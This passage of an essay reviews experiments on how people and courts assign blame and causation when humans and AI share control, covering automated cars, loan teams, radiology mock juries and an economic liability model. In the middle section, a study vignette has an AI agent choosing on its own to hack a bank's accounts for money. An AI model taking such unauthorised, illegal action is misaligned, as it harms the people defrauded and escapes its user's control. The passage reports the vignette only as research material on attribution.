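| 5 | 2,000 people, nationally representative of the US | Imitation news article | 2.6 points |

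The gap seems to arise because people go easier on a machine when a human is also involved. In Study 1, a machine that was the primary driver scored 57.2 when its backup was human and 68 for the same behaviour when its backup was also a machine. In Study 2, a machine driving alone scored 75.6, but only 59.5 when a human was supposed to be monitoring it and 48.5 when it was monitoring a human.

This is the closest experimental evidence for Elish's moral crumple zone, since people blamed the same machine less when an inattentive human was added. Awad and colleagues worry that juries will therefore be too lenient with manufacturers, and suggest that federal safety rules may be needed to compensate.

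The national sample gives that worry much less support. Study 5 used the same design as Study 4, but the gap fell from 10.7 points to 2.6. With 2,000 participants, a gap of 2.6 is unlikely to be chance, and the true figure is probably between 1 and 4. But people rated a human primary driver at about 69 and a machine in the same role at about 66, so they hardly excused the machine. Awad and colleagues report that 33 of 40 demographic subgroups blamed the human more, which shows that the tendency is widespread but not that it is strong.

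The ratings also don't measure each driver's share of the fault. Participants could give both drivers 100, so a 17-point gap doesn't mean they would have divided damages 58.5% to 41.5%.

### Blaming drivers who were less able to act

Beckers and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, tested whether people blame a driver less if they think the driver was less able to prevent the crash. They gave each of 250 people one of five stories. In each story, a partially automated car drives without trouble for a long time, then prompts the driver to take over in an emergency. The driver doesn't, and the car crashes.

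In one story the driver is paying attention. In the other four, the driver has been distracted for a few seconds or several minutes, either deliberately, such as by using the car's entertainment system, or because their mind wandered. Participants rated the driver's awareness and ability to take control, and how responsible the driver, the car and the manufacturer each were.

Participants understood that distraction makes taking over harder. They rated distracted drivers about 31 points lower for awareness, and they judged drivers who seemed less aware to be less able to avoid the crash. Yet they held distracted drivers about 10 points more responsible than attentive ones, and did not shift any blame to the car or its manufacturer. Overall, the car scored an estimated 65 points below the driver, and the manufacturer an estimated 56 points below.

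Beckers and colleagues think this is unreasonable, because people should be held less responsible when they are less able to control the outcome. That is too simple as a general rule. A drunk driver is less able to avoid a crash, but we don't usually consider him less responsible for it.

As in negligence law, a driver whose mind wandered has a stronger case for leniency than one who chose to use the car's screen. Participants did not clearly distinguish between the two, but with only 50 people per story, the experiment could have missed a difference of several points.

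Participants' comments suggest why they judged the driver so strictly. Many wrote that the driver should have been supervising, or had accepted that duty by choosing to use such a car. The few who mentioned human limits, such as slow reactions, assigned the driver less responsibility. The researchers had not told participants how hard it is to monitor a reliable machine, and most of them rarely or never drove a partially automated car. Better-informed people might judge differently, but the experiment did not test this.

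Participants blamed the driver more than the car by a far wider margin here than in any of the studies by Awad and colleagues. One likely reason is that the car signalled that it needed help. Participants may have thought that the car had worked as its designers intended and that only the driver had failed.

### Sharing a task with an AI at work

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar tendency in office work. Across four experiments, 1,801 participants read about a two-member team, either a human and an AI or two humans, that processes loans at a bank. An internal investigation finds that the team has made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they can repay, but nobody knows which member was at fault.

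Participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to say how much of the responsibility belonged to one human team member. In some versions this person was a fictional employee, and in others participants imagined themselves in the job.

| Study and mistake | Whose responsibility | With an AI partner | With a human partner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, discrimination | Their own | 47.8 | 40.8 | 7.0 |
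| 2, falsified customer finances | An employee's | 65.6 | 51.4 | 14.2 |
| 2, wrong file numbers | An employee's | 65.0 | 53.8 | 11.1 |
| 3, excessive loans | Their own | 58.9 | 48.5 | 10.4 |
| 4, discrimination | An employee's | 64.1 | 55.1 | 9.0 |
| 4, discrimination | Their own | 55.6 | 45.3 | 10.3 |

The human's score was between 7 and 14 points higher with an AI partner. (The paper gives one score as both 65.6 and 64.6. If 64.6 is correct, the largest difference would be 13.) The seriousness of the mistake made no significant difference. People took more responsibility when their partner was an AI, although they could easily have blamed it. In Study 1 their average was still below 50, so they did not take most of the responsibility.

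Nyilasy and colleagues argue that people see an AI as less autonomous because it works within limits set by others, so they see the human as the one who could have decided otherwise. In Study 2, participants rated the human as more autonomous when the partner was an AI, and this statistically accounted for 5.3 points of the average 12.2-point difference. The researchers also tested whether working with AI threatens people's self-worth and whether people see less of a mind in an AI, but neither explanation accounted for the effect.

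The evidence for autonomy is suggestive but not strong, because autonomy leaves more than half of the effect unexplained. Participants also rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so some may have chosen a rating to justify their earlier answer. A better test would vary the AI's freedom in the story and check whether participants' judgements of responsibility changed with it. The researchers did not preregister the studies, meaning they did not publicly commit to their hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. This makes it easier to choose a favourable analysis, although finding the same effect four times makes a fluke less likely.

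Participants also could not use the slider to hold anyone outside the team responsible, such as the bank for buying a bad AI or the developer for training it badly. If they could have, they might have assigned these companies some of the responsibility they gave to the human employee.

### Experiments that found more blame for the machine

Liu and Du (2021) found that people blamed an automated system more than a human driver. Like Awad and colleagues, they described a car controlled by both a human and an automated system, but in their stories only one of the two causes the crash. In one of their experiments, reanalysed by Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Road Rage Against the Machine*, 325 Chinese participants read a simulated news report of a fatal crash. Those who read that the automated system had caused it gave the system and its manufacturer 7.92 out of 10 for blame. Those who read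 that the driver had caused it gave the driver 7.42. For causal responsibility, the scores were 7.90 and 7.22.

Participants in Liu and Du's experiments also thought victims should receive more compensation when the automated system caused the crash than when the driver did. They found crashes caused by the system less acceptable, whether the victim was injured or killed (*People blame a vehicle's automated system more than its driver*, Society for Risk Analysis, 2021). Liu and Du think emotion is part of the explanation. The crash caused by the system provoked stronger negative feelings than the one caused by the driver (7.81 out of 10, against 7.04).

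The gap in blame was only half a point out of 10, and the way Liu and Du set up the comparison could explain some of it. Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2023) point out in *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* that Liu and Du's report described the machine's failure as a malfunction and the human's as inattentiveness. Readers may think a malfunction is worse. The question about the machine also covered both the system and its manufacturer, while the question about the human covered only the driver.

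However, other studies have found similar results for cars with a single driver. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) gave 198 people six stories in which a driver's mistake causes a crash. People blamed machine drivers more than human drivers for the same mistakes. *Are Autonomous Vehicles Blamed Differently?* (Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues), a larger experiment with 2,647 participants, found that people blamed autonomous vehicles more than human drivers when the story gave no details of the accident. Awad was an author of both papers and of the five studies that found more blame for humans. The results are compatible, because these stories had no human driver to share the blame with the machine.

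### What people expect each driver to foresee

Zhang and colleagues at Cardiff University found that whether people blame a human driver or an autonomous system more can depend on the type of accident. In their first experiment, 206 people in the UK imagined being a passenger in a car with an excellent safety record. Half read that an experienced human was driving, and half read that an advanced autonomous system was. They then judged six dangerous situations, each with three endings: a near miss, a minor accident and an accident with injuries.

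In five of the six situations, participants blamed the machine more than the human. The difference appeared only after an actual accident, not after a near miss. In the other situation, where pedestrians stepped out from in front of a stopped bus, participants blamed the human more. The researchers suspected that people expect a human, but not a machine, to realise that passengers leaving a bus may cross the road.

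A second experiment tested this idea with 200 people, using pairs of stories that differed in how much warning the driver had. In one version, a pedestrian at the edge of the pavement faces the road and looks both ways before stepping out. In the other, the pedestrian faces away from the road and steps backwards into it. As predicted, participants blamed the human more when there were clear warning signs and the machine more when there were not. They seem to expect humans to anticipate danger better and machines to react faster.

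The effect was small and only just statistically significant, so it needs replicating, but it does show that people do not always hold machines to a higher standard. The first experiment also supports this, because participants' trust in self-driving cars beforehand was almost unrelated to how much they blamed one afterwards.

Neither experiment involved shared control. If the same expectations apply to shared control, people will probably blame an overseer most for missing a danger that was visible well in advance, and less for failing to respond when the machine errs suddenly. That would roughly match the evidence on how quickly drivers can take over.

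### When the machine does not have a supervisor

In Awad and colleagues' stories, one driver monitors the other. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) examined cases where a human and a machine act autonomously and both contribute to the harm. They ran three studies with 628 participants in total, using stories about driving, medicine and military decisions.

In the first two studies, participants blamed whoever had broken a norm more than whoever had followed one, regardless of whether the human or the machine had broken it. In the third, the more participants blamed one of them, the less they blamed the other, again regardless of which was human.

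Meier and colleagues conclude that people hold machines to the same moral standards as humans when they see them as acting autonomously. This fits Nyilasy and colleagues' argument about autonomy, since if people excuse a machine because it seems constrained, they should not have that reason to excuse one that seems autonomous. But finding no significant difference among 628 people does not prove there is none. A gap as small as the one in Awad and colleagues' national sample would be easy to miss in studies of this size.

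### Why the results disagree

The experiments differ in several ways at once, so comparing their results cannot show which difference matters.

| Experiments | Roles | Who made a mistake | What "the machine" meant | Who received more blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awad and colleagues, missed interventions | One monitors the other | Both | Car or company | Human |
| Awad and colleagues, bad interventions | One monitors the other | Secondary driver | Car or company | Whoever made the mistake |
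| Beckers and colleagues | Human monitors | Human fails to take over | Car and company, rated separately | Human |
| Nyilasy and colleagues | Teammates | Unknown | AI system | Human, more than with a human partner |
| Liu and Du | Human monitors | Either one | System and company together | Machine |
| Zhang and colleagues | One driver | Open to judgement | Autonomous system | Depends on the warning signs |
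| Meier and colleagues | Independent | Varied | Machine | Whoever broke a norm |

The number of mistakes is one of the better-tested explanations. In Study 1 by Awad and colleagues, the same people judged stories with one mistake and with two. The gap between human and machine was about 2 points with one mistake and 17 with two. The stories also differed in that the bad intervention was an action and the missed intervention was a failure to act. Study 2 suggests that this difference was not the whole reason, because a machine that failed to swerve scored 75.6 when it was alone and much less when a human had failed too.

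The number of mistakes does not fully explain how people assign blame. When only one driver erred, Awad and colleagues found almost no difference in blame between human and machine, while Liu and Du found that people blamed the machine more.

Awad and colleagues also tested whether it matters who acts last. The old doctrine of last clear chance would put more of the blame for a missed intervention on the secondary driver. But the secondary driver scored 7 points lower than the primary driver in Study 2, and within 2 points of the primary driver in the other four studies. Ordinary people do not seem to share the intuition behind the doctrine, at least when both drivers fail to act.

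Whether the overseer is a professional affects blame more than the kind of lapse does. In *When both human and machine drivers make mistakes*, Zhai, Gao and colleagues (2023) studied public comments on the Uber crash in Tempe and then ran an experiment based on it. People held a professional test driver more responsible than the manufacturer, but held an ordinary driver and the manufacturer equally responsible. Some commenters thought boredom was inevitable in a test driver's job, while others thought a test driver could and should stay alert. In the experiment, whether the driver's lapse was passive or active made no significant difference, much as Beckers and colleagues found.

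How responsible people hold the human also depends on how much driving the human is expected to do. Zhai, Wang and Liu (2023), in *Human and machine drivers*, surveyed 1,657 people in China and South Korea using stories modelled on the same crash. The human's responsibility fell as the role changed from supervisor to backup driver to passenger, partly because participants thought the human had less control. The pattern was the same whether participants rated the human's responsibility or divided responsibility among the parties, so this difference in method is less likely to explain why other studies disagree.

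People consider more than control when they assign blame. *Not in Control, but Liable?* (Zhai, Wang and Liu, 2024) compared people riding in driverless cars with passengers in ordinary taxis, in seven experiments with 2,668 participants. Neither group could control the vehicle, but participants held those in driverless cars more responsible when it injured a pedestrian. They expected someone who uses a driverless car to foresee what might go wrong. This foresight concerns the decision to use the machine, whereas Zhang and colleagues tested foresight of danger on the road.

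None of these experiments tested the same pair of mistakes in both a supervised and an independent arrangement. Supervision is therefore a plausible but untested explanation for the difference between the findings of Awad and colleagues and those of Meier and colleagues. An experiment could test it by changing one sentence, telling some participants that the human had to monitor the machine and others that each was doing a separate job.

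Researchers have only partly tested whether it matters if "the machine" means the car or its manufacturer. From Study 2 onwards, Awad and colleagues asked some participants about the car and others about the manufacturer. They describe the ratings as similar but did not formally analyse the difference. Beckers and colleagues asked every participant about both and also found similar ratings. Neither team asked about the two together in a single question, as Liu and Du did.

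Outside driving, people may blame a machine and its maker for different reasons. In the three studies in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), participants blamed developers more when an algorithm's decision seemed unfair, and users more when it seemed harmful. Neither had much effect on blame for the machine itself, which depended on whether participants thought an AI could deserve blame at all. This matters for interpreting the driving vignettes, because a victim can sue the manufacturer but not the car. Someone who gives a car a low blame score may think the manufacturer did little wrong, or just that it makes no sense to blame a car.

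The sample matters, because the gap fell by 8 points when Awad and colleagues moved from online workers to a national sample without changing the design. The drop is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The national sample had a median age of 49, compared with 32 or 33 for the online workers in the first three studies, and fewer of its members had degrees. The researchers did not collect data on age or education for Study 4, and nobody has shown which difference between the groups caused the drop. Most of the other experiments also used online volunteers, so the effects they found could also be smaller in a national sample.

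Nationality is a weaker explanation. Zhai, Wang and Liu found the same pattern in China and South Korea. People in both Britain and China tended to blame a single machine driver more than a human one, and Chu and colleagues cite a similar American finding. But a direct comparison with China, Liu and Du's country, would require giving American and Chinese participants the same story with two mistakes, and no experiment described here did that.

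Zhou (2025) reviewed 146 studies that compared how people respond to artificial agents and to humans in matched interactions, and found that people attribute less responsibility to the artificial agents. This agrees with the experiments on teams and missed interventions, but seems to conflict with those on single drivers. The conflict may arise because people in the reviewed studies dealt with the agent themselves, whereas participants in the driving experiments mostly judged as outsiders. Nyilasy and colleagues compared these two perspectives directly. People held themselves less responsible than they held another employee, but working with an AI raised the responsibility they assigned to the human by about the same amount in both cases.

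## Do jurors follow the legal tests or their own intuitions?

Jurors probably do both, because the legal tests for causation rely heavily on common sense. Güver and Kneer point out in *Causation and the Silly Norm Effect* that courts, including the US Supreme Court, tend to rely on the "common understanding" of causation and often refuse to explain the term to juries. A juror who relies on intuition is therefore doing what the court asked. But people's intuitions about causes depend partly on who they think behaved badly, so a driver who looked away may seem more of a cause of a crash than the system that steered the car into it.

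### How blame affects judgments of cause

People pick out only a few of a harm's many but-for causes as "the cause". In *Proximate Cause Explained*, the philosopher Joshua Knobe and the legal scholar Scott Shapiro review experiments on how people choose. In one vignette, a receptionist keeps pens that administrative assistants may take but professors may not. An assistant and a professor each take one, leaving none when the receptionist later needs to write down a message. If either had not taken a pen, there would have been no problem. Participants tended to say that the professor had caused the problem and the assistant had not.

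Knobe and Shapiro think that when people look for the cause of a harm, they pick whatever was most abnormal, either because it was unusual or because it broke a rule. On their account, jurors first judge whether the defendant acted wrongly, then use that judgment to decide whether he caused the harm, and only then decide whether he should be liable. Jurors therefore do not simply work backwards from the verdict they want.

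Knobe and Shapiro argue that judges reason in the same way. In *Thompson v. Fox* (1937), a driver negligently broke a person's hip and a doctor then treated the fracture carelessly. The court held that the doctor's carelessness did not break the causal chain from the driver's negligence. In *Purchase v. Seelye* (1918), a railway worker went to hospital with a hernia that he blamed on the railway, and the surgeon mistook him for another patient and operated on the wrong side. The court held that the surgeon's mistake did break the causal chain. Neither doctor meant any harm, so Hart and Honoré's principle about deliberate acts does not easily distinguish the cases. Knobe and Shapiro offer the simpler explanation that the surgeon's mistake was much worse.

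If Knobe and Shapiro are right, an overseer's lapse should relieve a developer of liability only when it is more abnormal than what the developer did. Looking at a phone while driving is wrong but common, so it usually shouldn't relieve the developer. However, Knobe and Shapiro tested their account on court decisions discussed in a leading textbook, so it may describe judges better than jurors.

Other researchers think blame distorts people's judgments of cause. In a 1992 experiment by the psychologist Mark Alicke, a man crashes while speeding home. Participants were more likely to name him as the main cause if he was hurrying to hide cocaine than if he was hurrying to hide a present for his parents. His speeding contributed equally to the crash in both versions. Güver and Kneer found that breaking even a silly rule makes a person seem like more of a cause, and they too attribute this to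 blame.

Suppose a driver's licence expired a week before her car steered itself into a barrier. Under section 29 of the Third Restatement, the expired licence should not count against her, because it did not make the crash more likely. A jury affected by the bias that Güver and Kneer describe might hold it against her anyway.

### When an AI agent chooses how to do harm

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, studied how people judge causation when an AI agent does something illegal. They ran five experiments with British and American participants. Most of the experiments involved an AI that hacks accounts at a fictional bank. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each party had caused the losses. In the second experiment, about 160 people each read one of three versions of the scenario.

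| What happened | User's rating as a cause | AI's rating as a cause |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to hack the bank | 82 | 62 |
| The user asked for money and the AI chose to hack the bank | 51 | 80 |
| The AI chose both to seek money and to hack the bank | 48 | 78 |

Participants did not simply apply the but-for test. When the user had ordered the hack, they thought the hack would have been about equally unlikely without the user's contribution (24 out of 100) and without the AI's (22), but they rated the user 20 points higher than the AI as a cause.

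Carro and Lagnado explain this with Alicke's later theory that people assign blame according to control. Control includes whether someone acted freely, how directly their act produced the harm, and whether they wanted or foresaw it. An AI following an explicit order may seem less free than a person doing the same. To test this, they swapped the roles in a third experiment, in which an AI ordered a human to hack the bank and the human did so. The human scored above 80 and the AI below 60. People therefore saw the human as the main cause whether the human gave the order or carried it out.

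The fourth experiment added the AI's developer, who had either ignored the results of security tests or failed to run them. Participants rated the developer about as causal as a user who had ordered the hack or an AI that had chosen it. When the AI had chosen the hack, the user got the lowest rating, despite having left the AI running unsupervised. Leaving it unsupervised is fairly close to a missed intervention, but the user did not become a moral crumple zone. One reason may be that the user, unlike a driver, had no obvious duty to watch.

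In the final experiment, the researchers described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. When the AI had chosen to hack the bank, participants rated the user's causal role at 25, compared with 51 in the second experiment, where the AI was a single system. If this effect is real, a lawyer could help a user just by describing the machine in more detail. But the researchers recruited the two groups separately, and those in the final experiment were about eight years older on average, so the description may not explain the whole difference.

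### Avery's experiments on handoffs

In *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, Joseph Avery tested more directly whether people blame the human when a machine hands over control. He first gave 30 Americans eligible for jury service 16 short accident reports. In each, a car's AI tells the driver to take over, and the car crashes while the driver is in control. Participants rated fault from 0 (definitely the driver) to 100 (definitely the AI), with 50 meaning equal fault.

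The average was 12.5. Two more groups of 30 compared the driver with the AI's developers or with the company that created it, and their averages were almost the same, at 12.5 and 15.4. People were no more willing to blame the developers or the company than the AI itself.

Avery then asked 35 people about one accident each, using seven terms: fault, proximate cause, factual cause, ordinary cause, blame, legal liability and legal responsibility. People attributed each of these mostly to the driver, and their answers did not differ significantly between terms. Avery suggests that people merge concepts that lawyers keep apart. That may be true, but 35 people spread over 16 accidents are too few to rule out moderate differences.

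Avery calls the tendency to blame the person who receives control "fumble bias". But in many of his accident reports, a court would probably agree with the participants. None describes a driving error by the AI. In one, the driver hits another vehicle while changing lanes after an hour in control, and it is hard to see what the company did wrong.

The case for bias is stronger when the AI has driven for hours and hands over control in a very heavy rainstorm, moments before a crash. But participants were less one-sided about this accident. Among those who compared the driver with the developers, the average did not differ reliably from equal fault after Avery corrected for testing 16 reports.

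His second main experiment gave 130 participants a case about bail. An AI recommends bail of $40,000 for a 26-year-old Black man charged with assault and battery, although $5,000 would have been more usual. A judge, who must review every case, sets bail at that amount. The man cannot pay and spends a long time in jail before the charges are dropped. Auditors later suspect racial bias. For half of the participants, a human expert made the recommendation instead.

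On a scale of fault from 0 (the judge) to 100 (the adviser), the average was 37.6 when the adviser was an AI and 46.8 when it was human. The average for the human adviser did not differ reliably from an even split. People faulted the judge more when the recommendation came from a machine, so receiving a recommendation doesn't by itself explain the result. But the difference was only about 9 points, and the judge got far less of the fault than the drivers had.

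Avery thinks the difference arises because people do not see machines as moral actors. Participants rated the AI's moral capacity for the task at 18 out of 100, compared with 50 for the human expert and 63 for the judge. They also tended to assign more fault to those they considered more morally capable, but the correlation was weak and does not show that moral capacity was the reason. The judge also had the final say, which is a good reason to hold her more responsible than either adviser.

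In a further experiment, 80 people read the version with the AI, and half also read about research showing that people perform badly when machines hand decisions to them. The average was 38.3 without this information and 49.4 with it. Avery treats this as a partial correction of the bias, but nothing in the law makes an even split the right answer. The judge had a duty to review the case and was not reacting to an emergency. The information was also one-sided, because it told participants that handoffs set people up to fail. Opinions varied more among those who read it, and Avery suggests that it may have led some to blame the judge more.

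### The radiology mock juries

Experiments about radiologists come closer to a jury's task, because participants had to decide for or against a defendant. In a study led by Michael Bernstein, more than 1,300 adults considered lawsuits over a missed brain bleed and a missed chest abnormality, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used an AI and whether the AI had found the problem. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, his team then gave 282 people versions of the brain-bleed case to test whether the order of work matters. The radiologist missed the bleed in every version.

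| Study | What participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | The radiologist did not use AI | 56% |
| 2025 | The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| 2025 | The AI missed it too, and participants learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| 2025 | The AI found the bleed | 73% |
| 2026 | The AI found it, and the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result | 75% |
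| 2026 | The AI found it, and the radiologist read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result | 53% |

Participants may have been following the law when they judged a radiologist more harshly for dismissing a correct AI warning. But they knew the AI had been right, while the radiologist knew only that it had flagged the scan. Participants could not judge whether dismissing the flag was reasonable without knowing how often the AI raises false alarms.

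Bernstein says that people who know that an AI makes mistakes have more sympathy for radiologists who contradict it. But the fall from 50% to about 33% comes from the version in which the AI and the radiologist agreed, so we can't infer from it how much the same kind of information would help a radiologist who had overruled a correct AI.

The lower figure for reading the scan twice is also consistent with negligence law, since a second look is an extra precaution. Most participants evidently did not think that missing the bleed twice was worse. The experiment does not show whether the second reading itself lowered the figure or whether it mattered more that the radiologist had formed an opinion before seeing the AI's. AJMC (2026) notes that it is also unknown whether reading twice would reduce liability when the AI misses the problem too.

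Hospitals that respond to these results could create other problems. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists have strong incentives not to disagree with AI. Patients then undergo extra tests, which cause anxiety and expense.

Mock jurors give AI advice more weight than some lawyers expected. Price and colleagues warned that malpractice law could discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this with 2,000 American adults. They read about a patient who was harmed after a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice about a chemotherapy dose, and rated from 1 to 7 how reasonable the doctor's decision was. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate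 Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane et al., 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans, 1,358 German laypeople and 248 German doctors.

American participants gave the highest rating, 5.45, to a doctor who accepted the AI's advice to use the standard dose, and the lowest, 4.74, to one who rejected that advice. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, they gave 5.16 to a doctor who accepted the advice and 5.03 to one who rejected it, ratings the researchers consider equivalent. Participants seem to have treated both standard practice and the AI's advice as good reasons for a doctor's decision. The law gives standard practice more weight than they did, though a court may accept that a careful doctor had a good reason to depart from it.

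### Where jurors and the law agree

Foreseeability matters both to jurors and in law. In Zhang and colleagues' second experiment, people blamed a human driver more than a machine when a pedestrian had given clear warning that they would step out. Carro and Lagnado found that participants thought a developer who had ignored its own security tests was best able to foresee the hack, even though the developer was far removed from the event.

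Jurors may excuse a developer because the driver was foreseeably careless, even when the law would not. Legally, a driver's lapse does not relieve the developer of liability if the lapse was one of the risks that made the design defective. Avery asked his 35 participants whether the driver's behaviour superseded any negligence by the AI, its developers or its parent company. They leaned towards yes, with an average of 66 on a scale where 50 meant "unsure". But the question did not explain what "supersede" means, and the accident reports they read contained no evidence of negligent design.

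Jurors may also be less lenient than the law toward an overseer who had too little time to act. Avery's participants mostly blamed drivers even when the crash came within a minute of a handoff. But negligence law treats drivers who choose to be distracted as harshly as the participants in Beckers and colleagues' experiment did.

Neither the legal tests nor jurors' intuitions give decisive weight to the last opportunity to avoid harm. Participants in studies by Awad and colleagues and by Carro and Lagnado did not simply blame whoever acted last. Carro and Lagnado's participants thought a user who ordered a hack was more of a cause than the AI that carried it out. To persuade jurors that the driver was the sole cause, a developer will probably need to show that the driver behaved very badly, not just that he could have braked.

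Comparing how jurors and experimental participants treat alternative designs is harder, because few vignettes mention one. Jurors hear experts argue about whether a safer design was feasible, but Avery's participants heard nothing about what the company could have done differently. Carro and Lagnado's participants learned exactly what the developer had failed to do, and rated that failure highly as a cause. Some of the leniency towards manufacturers in experiments may therefore arise because the vignettes leave out the manufacturer's choices. The *Benavides* jurors heard about Tesla's choices in detail and placed a third of the fault on the company.

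Jurors may be less able to distinguish degrees of wrongdoing by a developer. Carro and Lagnado's participants judged the developer similarly whether it had ignored worrying test results or had never run the tests. A court could treat knowingly releasing a dangerous product as much worse than failing to test it, and as grounds for punitive damages. However, the two versions also differed in what the user had asked for, which may have affected participants' judgments.

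Most experiments do not ask people to divide fault as a jury must, in percentages that add up to 100 and go only to people or organisations. A juror who thinks the AI was the main cause has to decide whether to add its share to the developer's. When Avery replaced "the AI" with its developers or its company, the driver still received most of the fault. But when Carro and Lagnado let participants rate the AI and the developer separately, participants often rated both highly. A verdict form that names only the driver and the manufacturer could therefore lead jurors to divide fault differently from people in either experiment.

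### What a trial adds

At a trial, both sides question the witnesses, and expert evidence could make a machine's failure more vivid or show that an attentive driver had plenty of time to react. Jurors also have to pay attention for longer than people in experiments, and a court can't remove them as easily as researchers can exclude participants. Tacconelli and colleagues excluded more than 40% of their lay participants for not finishing a short survey or failing its attention checks.

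Jurors can correct one another's misunderstandings of the law during deliberation, but group discussion can also make people's existing views more extreme. Avery worries that deliberation would make fumble bias worse. He also cites a 1966 study of American juries, which found that the side ahead in the first vote nearly always won.

If so, modest differences in individual jurors' views could have large effects on verdicts. Suppose we draw 12 jurors at random from people like those in the 2026 radiology study. If the radiologist read the scan once, more than half of the jurors would initially side with the patient in about 95% of juries. If he read it twice, that would fall to about 47%. The second reading reduces the share of individuals who side with the patient by 22 percentage points, but it reduces the share of juries with a majority for the patient by 48 points. This is only a rough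 guide, because real jurors on a case all hear the same lawyers, so their views aren't independent.

### Can courts reduce the bias?

Better instructions are the easiest remedy. Under Connecticut's standard instruction, negligence is a proximate cause if it was a "substantial factor" in the harm, meaning that it contributed in more than a trivial way. Avery suggests also explaining how proximate cause differs from factual cause, moral blame and legal liability, much as lawyers explain the burden of proof by contrasting civil and criminal trials. He has not tested this. His 35 participants gave similar answers about factual and proximate cause even though they received short definitions of both. But they were told little more about proximate cause than that it was enough to make someone liable, so a clearer definition might work better.

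Expert testimony has more support. The bail experiment suggests that people change their minds when they learn how badly humans perform after a handoff, and the 2025 radiology study suggests that they also do so when they learn a machine's error rate. Courts would need to check that such evidence fits the facts, since research on fading attention does little to help a driver who was watching a film. The other side could call its own expert, so the effect would probably be smaller than in Avery's experiment.

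Under federal rules, judges can ask for a special verdict, in which jurors answer specific factual questions instead of just naming a winner. In a case about driver assistance, the form could ask separately whether the monitoring was defective, whether a better system would have prevented the crash, and how much time the driver had. Separate findings would address Tesla's complaint in *Benavides* that nobody can tell which defect the jury found. But jurors who have already decided whom to blame can still choose the answers that lead to that result.

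Avery also proposes splitting trials, so that jurors decide causation before they hear the rest of the case. Judge Carl Rubin did this in lawsuits over Bendectin, a drug that parents blamed for birth defects, because sympathy for the children seemed to be affecting jurors' views of the science. Splitting the trial would be risky in a shared-control case. Whether a design caused a crash often depends on whether it made the driver complacent, and the evidence for that overlaps with the evidence of the developer's wrongdoing. If jurors first heard only about the crash, the only rule-breaker they knew of would be the inattentive driver, which, by Knobe and Shapiro's account, would make the driver seem even more of a cause.

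The most drastic option is to take the decision away from jurors. In Germany, judges decide malpractice cases and rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. In Tacconelli and colleagues' experiment, German doctors rated the fictional doctor's decisions about 0.7 points more reasonable on the 7-point scale than American laypeople did. German laypeople were slightly harsher than the Americans, so the doctors' leniency probably came from their profession rather than their nationality.

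The AI influenced the doctors no less than it did laypeople, and may have influenced them more, since they rated accepting its advice as equally reasonable whether or not it recommended the standard dose. Most court-appointed experts have more experience of assessing malpractice than these doctors, and a judge could overrule the experts. Even so, replacing jurors with doctors might mainly help doctors who are sued and leave the AI's influence on the verdict in place.

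## Which liability rules give developers and overseers reason to take care?

Economists judge a liability rule mainly by how people behave under it before an accident. The usual aim is to minimise the cost of precautions plus the expected harm, which is the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss. On this view, it can make sense to make someone who did nothing wrong bear a loss, if that person can prevent accidents most cheaply. It can also make sense not to prevent some accidents, because a precaution may cost more than the harm it avoids.

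### Two precautions that can replace each other

Suppose a self-employed operator leases an AI-controlled crane and oversees it herself. An accident would injure a passer-by and cause a loss of $1,000,000. The crane has a 1% chance of making a dangerous error in any month. The developer can cut this chance to 0.4% by spending $2,000 a month on testing. The operator normally catches 50% of errors. She catches 80% if she watches closely, but the extra effort costs her the equivalent of $1,500 a month.

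If neither takes care, the expected harm is 0.01 × 0.5 × $1,000,000, or $5,000 a month. The table also shows what happens if close watching raises her catch rate only to 60%.

| Who takes care | Cost of care | Total if she can catch 80% | Total if she can catch 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Developer only | $2,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Overseer only | $1,500 | $3,500 | $5,500 |
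| Both | $3,500 | $4,300 | $5,100 |

If she can catch 80% of errors, she should watch closely and the developer should not spend money on precautions. Having both take care would be wasteful, because once the developer's care has cut the crane's errors to 0.4% of months, close watching costs $1,500 and prevents only $1,200 of harm. If she can catch only 60%, the developer should take care instead. The best precaution for the same crane therefore depends on how many errors a person can realistically catch.

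The developer and the operator also act in sequence. Donald Wittman (1981) and Steven Shavell (1983) modelled accidents in which one party acts before the other, and Wittman applied his analysis to the doctrine of last clear chance. Once an error is obvious, the operator can stop the crane with almost no effort, so the law should give her a reason to do so. But if she always bears the whole loss because she had the last chance, the developer has no reason to prevent errors. Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, add that these models do not directly apply to AI advice. A court cannot observe how hard an operator thought about a recommendation, so it cannot easily hold her to a standard of care.

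### The crane under different rules

We assume for now that everyone can pay damages, that both parties know the probabilities, and that the price of the lease does not depend on the crane's safety. In the first case, the operator can catch only 60% of errors.

If the overseer is liable for everything, her expected cost is $5,000 a month if she doesn't watch closely and $5,500, including her effort, if she does, so she doesn't. The developer pays nothing for accidents and doesn't invest either. The total expected cost is $5,000 a month.

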